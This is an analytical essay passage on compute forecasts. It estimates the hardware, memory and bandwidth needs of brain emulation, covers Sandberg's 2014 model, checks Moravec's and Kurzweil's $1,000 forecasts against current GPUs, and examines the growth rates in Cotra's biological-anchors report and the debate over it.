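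*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run, which used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The JUPITER entry is a projection. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran their software on up to 1,024 GPUs of an Italian machine, enough for 230 million neurons, and calculated that a network of cortical size would fit on JUPITER. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes the human-scale simulation on JUPITER as a plan.

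Large simulations have usually run much slower than a brain. The one on Japan's K computer ran 2,482 times slower than real time, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). The macaque model ran only about 15 times slower than real time, but it is less than 1/20,000 the size of a human brain. Feng and colleagues don't say how many seconds of brain activity their run simulated. If the roadmap's requirement of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s applied to their model, it would have run about 40 times slower than real time.

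The run on LineShine sustained only about 1% of the machine's peak speed, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per node at 64 bits. The mouse simulation reached less than 2% of the speed Fugaku achieves on the TOP500 test. Simulating a spiking network takes only a little arithmetic for each synapse fetched from memory, so memory limits the speed.

A forecast based on AI-like utilisation could therefore be far too early. At 1% of peak speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes about 100,000 H100s instead of 2,500, and a cluster of that size costs around $5 billion. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the same computing power will cost $1 million in about 2056. Utilisation on GPUs could be higher or lower than on LineShine, and better software could improve it.

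### Memory and communication

The 2008 roadmap forecast that memory would be the easier requirement to meet. It estimated that $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking network in 2019, 23 years before the same amount would buy the necessary speed on commodity computers. Sandberg's 2014 model leaves out memory for the same reason. However, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that memory capacity and the connections between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains.

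An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 8,000 terabytes takes 100,000 of them, or $2.6 billion in chips. The arithmetic needs only about 1,000 H100s at peak speed. The 100 terabytes in the earlier example of a slow emulation was only illustrative. With the roadmap's figure, memory determines the number of chips even for an emulation that runs in real time.

Newer evidence suggests that the requirement is smaller, but still large. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates 15–30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3–4 million FLOP/s for each neuron in a mouse brain, depending on whether the neuron is modeled as a point or as five compartments. If human neurons need the same, a human brain needs 1,300–2,600 terabytes and at most 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Feng and colleagues needed a similar amount of memory on LineShine, where the whole brain fit only on 4,608 or more nodes, and 4,608 nodes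 have 2,650 terabytes in total.

Even 1,300 terabytes would take 16,000 H100s, costing about $420 million. If memory per dollar keeps growing 9% a year, the price will take 70 years to fall to $1 million. This is a reason to store only part of the model in such expensive memory. Each LineShine node has eight times as much ordinary memory as fast memory, and keeps only the most frequently used data in fast memory.

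But slower memory creates a bandwidth problem. A program that reads all 8,000 terabytes a thousand times a second, once for each update, has to move 8 × 10¹⁸ bytes a second. That is about 54 times what even the fast memory on LineShine's 18,432 nodes can deliver. Memory bandwidth also grows more slowly than computing speed, and the bandwidth between chips has grown more slowly still, by 1.4-fold every two years.

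An "event-driven" program can avoid much of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire ten times a second, it reads each synapse ten times a second instead of a thousand, and the traffic falls to 8 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that event-driven methods also reduce the number of operations by a couple of orders of magnitude. A hundredfold reduction would cut the cost of the chips for the arithmetic from $26 million to $260,000, which a laboratory could afford today, but the emulation would still need the same amount of memory.

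Event-driven simulation may not save that much computation. Detailed neuron models are hard to convert to it because they change continuously, and in a densely connected network with many spikes, tracking the events can cancel the savings. Some chips are designed for this kind of simulation, but the largest system of them that the 2025 report mentions, Intel's Hala Point, has 128 billion synapses. Emulating a human brain with 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such systems.

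Even in an event-driven model, spikes have to reach neurons on other chips. The average message on LineShine was 357 bytes, but network links are efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues combined messages with nearby destinations and sent some of them early, so that they travelled during the natural delays between neurons. The program ran 59–262% faster than with standard communication software.

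### Why these simulations are not emulations

An emulation has to reproduce the causal processes inside a particular brain, and the human-scale simulations lack the data to do this. Feng and colleagues started from MRI scans, which show the volume of grey matter and the rough direction of nerve fibres but can't resolve individual synapses. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and estimated how strongly the blocks connect. Within those limits, the program assigned individual connections at random and drew their strengths and delays from normal distributions.

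The synapses also never change. The researchers left out learning because they considered the biological evidence too weak to model it across the whole brain. An emulation of a person that worked this way would lack that person's memories and couldn't form new ones. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* bases its hardware estimates on two models, and even the more complex one omits long-term changes in synapses, so those estimates may be well below what an emulation needs.

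One way CerebroSim saves memory is by discarding synapses and generating the same ones again whenever a neuron fires. It can do this because it generates them from random numbers. In tests on a small part of the brain, this and a compressed index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation would have to store all its synapses, because each one would hold a measured value that experience can change. A memory forecast based on the most efficient simulations therefore underestimates how much memory an emulation needs.

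Neuroscientists are far from having those measurements. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Only 104 of its approximately 16,000 neurons have been fully checked. The images for a complete brain would fill more than 2 × 10²¹ bytes, about 250,000 times the roadmap's estimate of the memory needed to run a spiking network. Better compression could reduce the storage needed, but storing and analysing a scan may cost more than running the finished model.

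Having as many neurons as a brain is also weak evidence that a model behaves like one. Feng and colleagues compared simulated activity in healthy and epileptic conditions, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking networks and real brain scans. Their run shows that a computer can simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, which simulated 6 billion neurons, had predicted that the supercomputers of the 2020s would be able to do this. The date of the first emulation also depends on scanning and neuroscience.

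### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg tried to include those other two requirements. His model generates 100,000 possible futures, each with its own budget, level of detail and pace of progress. An emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready:

- **Hardware.** The model picks a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology, and finds the year when a budget between $1 million and $1 billion buys enough computing power. The median budget is about $32 million. Price-performance follows an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off.
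- **Scanning.** Serious work starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
- **Neuroscience.** Researchers also have to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg considers this the hardest part to predict and gives it a standard deviation of 30 years.

The median arrival date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% come before 2040. Hardware arrives last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

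These figures cover only the futures in which an emulation arrives. In the other 20%, computing power levels off before it is sufficient. Including those futures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40%. With an older set of price data, the median moves to 2059, but computing power never becomes sufficient in 51% of futures, so the chance of an emulation by then is about 25%. Changing only the curve, from S-shaped to exponential, moves the median to 2115, about half a century later.

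The range of possible price-performance is also implausibly wide. For 2100, the 90% interval runs from about 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that uses single atoms as bits. At the top of his range, one dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such a computer. The early and middle dates depend much less on these extremes than the late dates do.

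Sandberg describes the result as largely a combination of his own guesses. He also leaves out the cost of energy, even though some early emulations in the model use more electricity than the world produces. The model is still useful for seeing under what conditions hardware would determine the date.

Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. *What are memories made of?*, a survey on the physical basis of memory, asked them when the first emulation of a human brain would exist. The median answer was a 10% chance by 2075 and a 50% chance by around 2125, though the later date is imprecise because the question had no options between 2095 and 2125. For a mouse, the median date for a 50% chance was 2065. Yet the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a single modern GPU is already fast enough to run a simplified mouse brain, and that a few would have enough memory. Unless an emulation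 needs much more detail than that, most of the wait for a mouse must be for something other than computing power.

### If the hardware is ready first

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation uses a project's whole budget. A project that spends $1 billion can run one copy in real time. As with a training run, a laboratory with $1 million has to wait another ten price halvings, or 25 years at the slower rate.

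If neuroscience or scanning arrives last, the price of computation keeps falling while everyone waits. Suppose a model needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and $1 million buys that much in 2037, as it does for H100 chips at peak speed if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years. If neuroscientists finish the model in 2064, the price has halved another 10.8 times:

**emulations per $1 million = 2^(years since $1 million could buy one / doubling time) = 2^(27 / 2.5) ≈ 1,800**

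Each emulation then needs about $560 worth of chips. If the laboratory can get the model, it can run an emulation as soon as a large company can. Price-performance no longer determines the date of the first emulation, but it determines how many each buyer can run.

Sandberg calls this surplus "overshoot" and measures it as the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the first one arrives. When hardware is the bottleneck, the number is between 0.001 and 1. Otherwise it can be far larger. The densest half of his scenarios stays below 1,000, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10¹⁶. Those upper figures rely on the same extreme assumptions about future computers. If the price of computing can fall at most 100,000-fold, as in *GATE*, $1 million could never run more than about 3,800 spiking-network emulations.

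Total computing power limits how many brain emulations could run worldwide. If someone finished a usable spiking-network model today, the world's AI chips would be fast enough to run about 8,000 copies in real time at 40% utilisation. But each copy would need 8,000 terabytes of memory, and the chips have enough for only about 200 copies. The same chips couldn't quite run a single copy of an electrophysiological model.

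A buyer could also use the surplus to run one emulation faster, up to a point. Feng and colleagues found that spreading a simulation of half a brain over four times as many nodes, from 2,304 to 9,216, gave 93% of the ideal speedup. With 18,432 nodes the share dropped to 71%, because the program could no longer fully overlap communication with computation. Extra chips are therefore probably more useful for running more copies than for making one copy much faster.

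The last requirement to be met also affects how much warning people get and how varied the first emulations are. If hardware is last, emulations of smaller brains should work years before a human one. On commodity trends, the roadmap puts a mouse emulation 19 years before a human one. If neuroscience is last, Sandberg expects that a breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of no apparent progress. If scanning is last, the first emulations might all be copies of the few brains that have been scanned.

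The economic effect could also be sudden. Sandberg suggests that an emulation starts to compete with human workers when its hardware costs roughly $1 million. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first emulations would cost more than that, and the price would fall to $1 million gradually. In the 2064 example, the hardware for the first emulation would already cost far less than $1 million.

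## Checking a forecast against older ones

Before the 2008 roadmap, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had each forecast when about $1,000 would buy as much computation as a human brain performs. For computing speed, Moravec's forecast has roughly held so far, while Kurzweil's has missed by a wide margin. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumes a much larger budget, that of the largest AI project of its day. The date it gives is still in the future, but six years of data are enough to check the growth rates behind it.

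### Moravec's estimate from the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) extrapolates from the retina, whose function robot-vision programs can partly imitate. Moravec estimated that the retina makes about ten million detections of edges and motion per second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

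Moravec supported this estimate with an example from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This is weak support, since he had no separate evidence for that fraction.

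Moravec plotted MIPS per $1,000 for 150 computers built since 1900. After the war, this figure doubled every two years. It doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

He also predicted that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars would be fast enough within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would devote one to imitating a single human when millions of humans were available. He therefore chose $1,000 as a price at which humanlike machines would make economic sense.

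His date allowed for the trend to slow. By his account, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, so price-performance had to double 26.6 times. That would take until 2017 if it doubled every 12 months, or until 2030 if it doubled every 18 months.

### Kurzweil's estimate from synapses

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) uses a requirement 200 times as large. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this conservatively high and noted that other estimates were lower by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

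He started with $2,000 worth of neural-network chips, which in 1997 could do about 2 billion connection calculations per second. He expected the number of processors and their speed each to double every two years, so total computing speed would double every year. After 23 doublings, in 2020, $2,000 worth of chips would match a brain. An ordinary $1,000 personal computer would match one in 2025, because general-purpose calculations cost more, and supercomputers would do so around 2010.

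Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) fitted a curve whose growth rate itself increases. The curve reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023, although he still gives 2020 for personal computers elsewhere in the essay. Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him as expecting 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by around 2020.

Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast the largest machines well. According to Forbes, Kurzweil put IBM's Blue Gene/L at 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2005, which matches Moravec's requirement three years before the end of the decade he had allowed. China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2013, three years later than Kurzweil expected.

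### What $1,000 buys now

Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in the late 1990s is worth about $2,000 today. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which cost less than $2,500 in 2025, is close to that budget. Nvidia rates it at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, and at twice that for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. Data-centre chips offer similar value. Epoch AI's sales data imply that $2,000 bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in late 2025, measured at 16 bits except for the GB300, which is counted at its 8-bit performance.

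| Forecast | Calculations per second | Date for $1,000 | RTX 5090's shortfall, 32 bits | RTX 5090's shortfall, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030 | None | None |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020 | 190-fold | 95-fold |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 190-fold | 95-fold |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2020 | 95-fold | 48-fold |

The table counts one instruction or calculation as one FLOP, which favors both forecasters. Moravec meant general-purpose instructions, but a graphics card is fast only when it can do many similar operations at once. The image processing behind his estimate is that kind of work, though. The card may also cost more now than it did in 2025. If its price has doubled since then, as the price of Nvidia's workstation card nearly has, $2,000 still doesn't buy the computing power Moravec said was needed, and price-performance has to double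 about once more before 2030.

Kurzweil's dates fail on any reasonable conversion. Adjusted for inflation, price-performance doubled about every 19 months from his 1997 starting point to the RTX 5090, instead of every 12. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) tests another version of his forecast, which allowed $4,000 in 2019, or about $6,000 after inflation. According to the post, an Apple iMac Pro costing more than $10,000 performed 11 trillion operations per second, about 1/1,800 of what Kurzweil expected. A complete workstation is an expensive way to buy operations, but better-chosen hardware would not have closed the gap.

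#### Which brain estimate is right

Whether these forecasts were right depends on how much computation a brain performs, which can't be determined from the card's price and speed. If 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough, $1,000 in 1990s money bought that speed in about 2025, so Moravec was right and Kurzweil's 2020 was about five years early. If the brain needs 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, price-performance has to double about seven more times from the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that $2,000 bought in late 2025. That would take until 2040 at two years per doubling or 2044 at two and a half. Moravec would then be at least ten years too early and Kurzweil at least 20.

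Neither estimate is meant for an emulation of a particular person. Moravec assumed efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and said his figure was probably too low to simulate actual neurons. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed about 10¹⁹ calculations per second for copying an individual's brain, a thousand times what he thought necessary to reproduce its abilities.

#### The memory forecasts

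Both men were much too optimistic about memory. Moravec assigned one byte to each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a similar amount, 10¹⁵ bits, by 2023. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less than Moravec's figure. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than graphics card memory, but not thousands of times cheaper.

Moravec relied on the rule that computers have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS of speed, which had held for decades. He argued that customers keep the ratio steady by spending each additional dollar on whichever of the two would help them more. The RTX 5090 has about 0.0003 megabytes per MIPS. Therefore, $1,000 can't buy both the speed and the memory that Moravec specified, and it almost certainly won't by 2030.

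### Kurzweil's forecast for the whole world

Kurzweil's 2005 book also forecast total computing power, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030. The machines built in one year would then do 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he estimated was as many as all living human brains combined.

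Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices and, if anything, too cautious about spending. AI alone accounts for almost $1 trillion of capital spending in 2026, though some of that pays for buildings. The AI chips sold in 2025 have a combined peak of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP/s, yearly sales would have to grow 7,700-fold. If they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will get there around 2035, a few years later than he forecast. If spending stays flat and price-performance doubles every two years, they will get there around 2051. Kurzweil's forecast for the world could therefore turn out much more accurate than his forecast for the $1,000 buyer, but only if spending grows far beyond the trillion dollars he assumed.

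### Cotra's growth rates

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review of her report. The report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), gave a median date of 2052 for the first transformative model that a project could afford to train, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

Cotra estimated the requirement by taking a weighted average of several biological comparisons, or "anchors". The most extreme is all the computation in animal brains over all of evolution, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. That essay describes the AI of 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

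Cotra expected spending to grow 1.4-fold a year, computation per dollar about 1.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.3-fold, which together multiply effective computing power by 2.4 each year. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the expected growth as 3.6-fold, which doesn't match her three rates.) At constant rates, crossing the gap takes 12 / log 2.4, or about 32 years from 2020, which reproduces the 2052 median. The full model includes limits on spending and prices and a wide spread of requirements, but the simple version is good enough to compare the errors. Each date in the table's last column comes from correcting one rate and leaving the others as Cotra had them.

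| Factor | Cotra, growth per year | Observed, growth per year | Date with this rate corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35-fold | 2051 |
| Spending | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 2044 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | 1.4-fold | 2043 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 2036 |
| All four | 2.4-fold | 10.8-fold | 2032 |

The observed rates are estimates from earlier sections. Their product is close to the 10.7-fold growth that John Crox found in a 2025 comparison of forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Price-performance was Cotra's best guess. Using 49% growth a year instead of 35% would move the date in that row only to 2048.

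#### How the algorithmic estimate went wrong

Algorithmic efficiency moved the date most, by 16 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's warning that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to reach the same performance, so the number of operations needed had halved about every 16 months.

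Cotra then assumed slower progress than the study had found. She reasoned that researchers could optimise image classifiers directly for a well-defined test, but couldn't do that for a transformative model that didn't yet exist. It might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

Using the 16-month halving time unchanged would have given 2045. About seven of the 16 years therefore come from her adjustment, and the other nine from relying on image recognition, where methods improved more slowly than they later did for language models. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this difference to researchers having already made the easy improvements in image classification, while many remained in frontier AI.

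According to the same essay, correcting this one rate would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. In the simple calculation, the rate matters less than that, since correcting either spending or run length alone would have moved the date by eight or nine years. The ranking of the three errors also depends on the uncertain estimate that methods improved threefold a year. If they had improved only 1.6-fold a year, the slow end of the plausible range, correcting that rate would give 2046, and the other two errors would each have mattered slightly more than this one.

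#### Later revisions

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model that allowed AI to speed up AI research, and its median was 2043. Crox put observed growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

These revisions don't prove that 2052 was wrong, since people still disagree about whether AI has met any such threshold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the forecast twenty years too late in comparison with newer forecasts. The corrected date of 2032 also assumes that all four trends continue until then. If training runs stop getting longer in 2027 and spending stops growing at the end of 2028, the date moves to 2034. If methods also stop improving after a 1,000-fold gain, it moves to 2061, later than Cotra's original median, so the original date could still turn out to be right even though the growth rates for the first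 six years were wrong.

### The argument over biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, because they can't infer how much computation a machine will need from how much the brain uses. He also argued that unpredictable paradigm changes are more realistic than steady algorithmic progress. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page that collects passages from a review of the debate, lists these as his main arguments. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra predicted.

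*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such change had happened by early 2026, and that progress had been smooth enough to measure in the units Cotra chose. Around 2024, models began doing more computation when used, which the essay considers a real shift but too small to invalidate the method. The essay also agrees with Yudkowsky about the direction of the error. He had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

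The same essay also replies that the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised her model, replaced the anchors with his own estimate.

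The anchors cancel out, but this shows only that their average is stable. All of them could be too high. An error in the requirement moves the date less when computing power grows quickly. Each tenfold error moves it by 2.7 years at Cotra's growth rates and by about one year at the observed rates, so a thousandfold error would move it by about eight years or three, respectively. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore less damaging to a short forecast with fast growth, and more so if growth slows before the requirement is met.

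Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argued more narrowly that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the halving time of prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. This criticism has held up well, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Changing the algorithmic rate alone can move the date by 16 years, so using a range for that rate would have widened the forecast considerably.

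### Five questions to ask of a forecast

1. Is a budget stated? Kurzweil's 1999 book gives $1,000 for 2019 in a chapter summary and $4,000 for the same year in the chapter itself, while the calculation for 2020 starts from $2,000 worth of chips. At his rate of progress, a fourfold difference in budget is worth only two years. If price-performance doubles every two to two and a half years, it is worth four or five.

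2. Does the trend include growing spending? Cotra's does. Without it, her other two rates would take 53 years to cross the same gap, which moves the date from 2052 to 2073. That is the date for a buyer who never spends more than the largest AI project did in 2020. The 2008 roadmap made the opposite mistake when it treated the speed trend of the largest supercomputers as a trend in price.

3. Does the date refer to the first user or to many? Moravec gave both dates, about 2008 for a supercomputer and before 2030 for a home computer. Someone who quotes only one of them could make him seem 20 years more optimistic or pessimistic than he was. The word "affordable" doesn't settle the matter, because Cotra applies it to the largest spender.

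4. Are precision and utilisation consistent? Nvidia also advertises the RTX 5090 at about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, using 4-bit numbers and sparsity. By that measure, the card falls only threefold short of Kurzweil's 2005 requirement, instead of 95-fold at 32 bits. Utilisation affects Moravec's forecast too, since he counted instructions that a program actually carries out. At 40% of its 32-bit peak, the card does about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which delays his date by about three years if price-performance doubles every two and a half.

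5. Is the requirement held fixed? Kurzweil gave 2020 in both 1999 and 2005, but halved the number of calculations in between. With the original requirement, the later forecast would have slipped to 2021 at his own rate of progress. Cotra's requirement falls every year by design, so her date can't be used for a job that needs a fixed number of operations.
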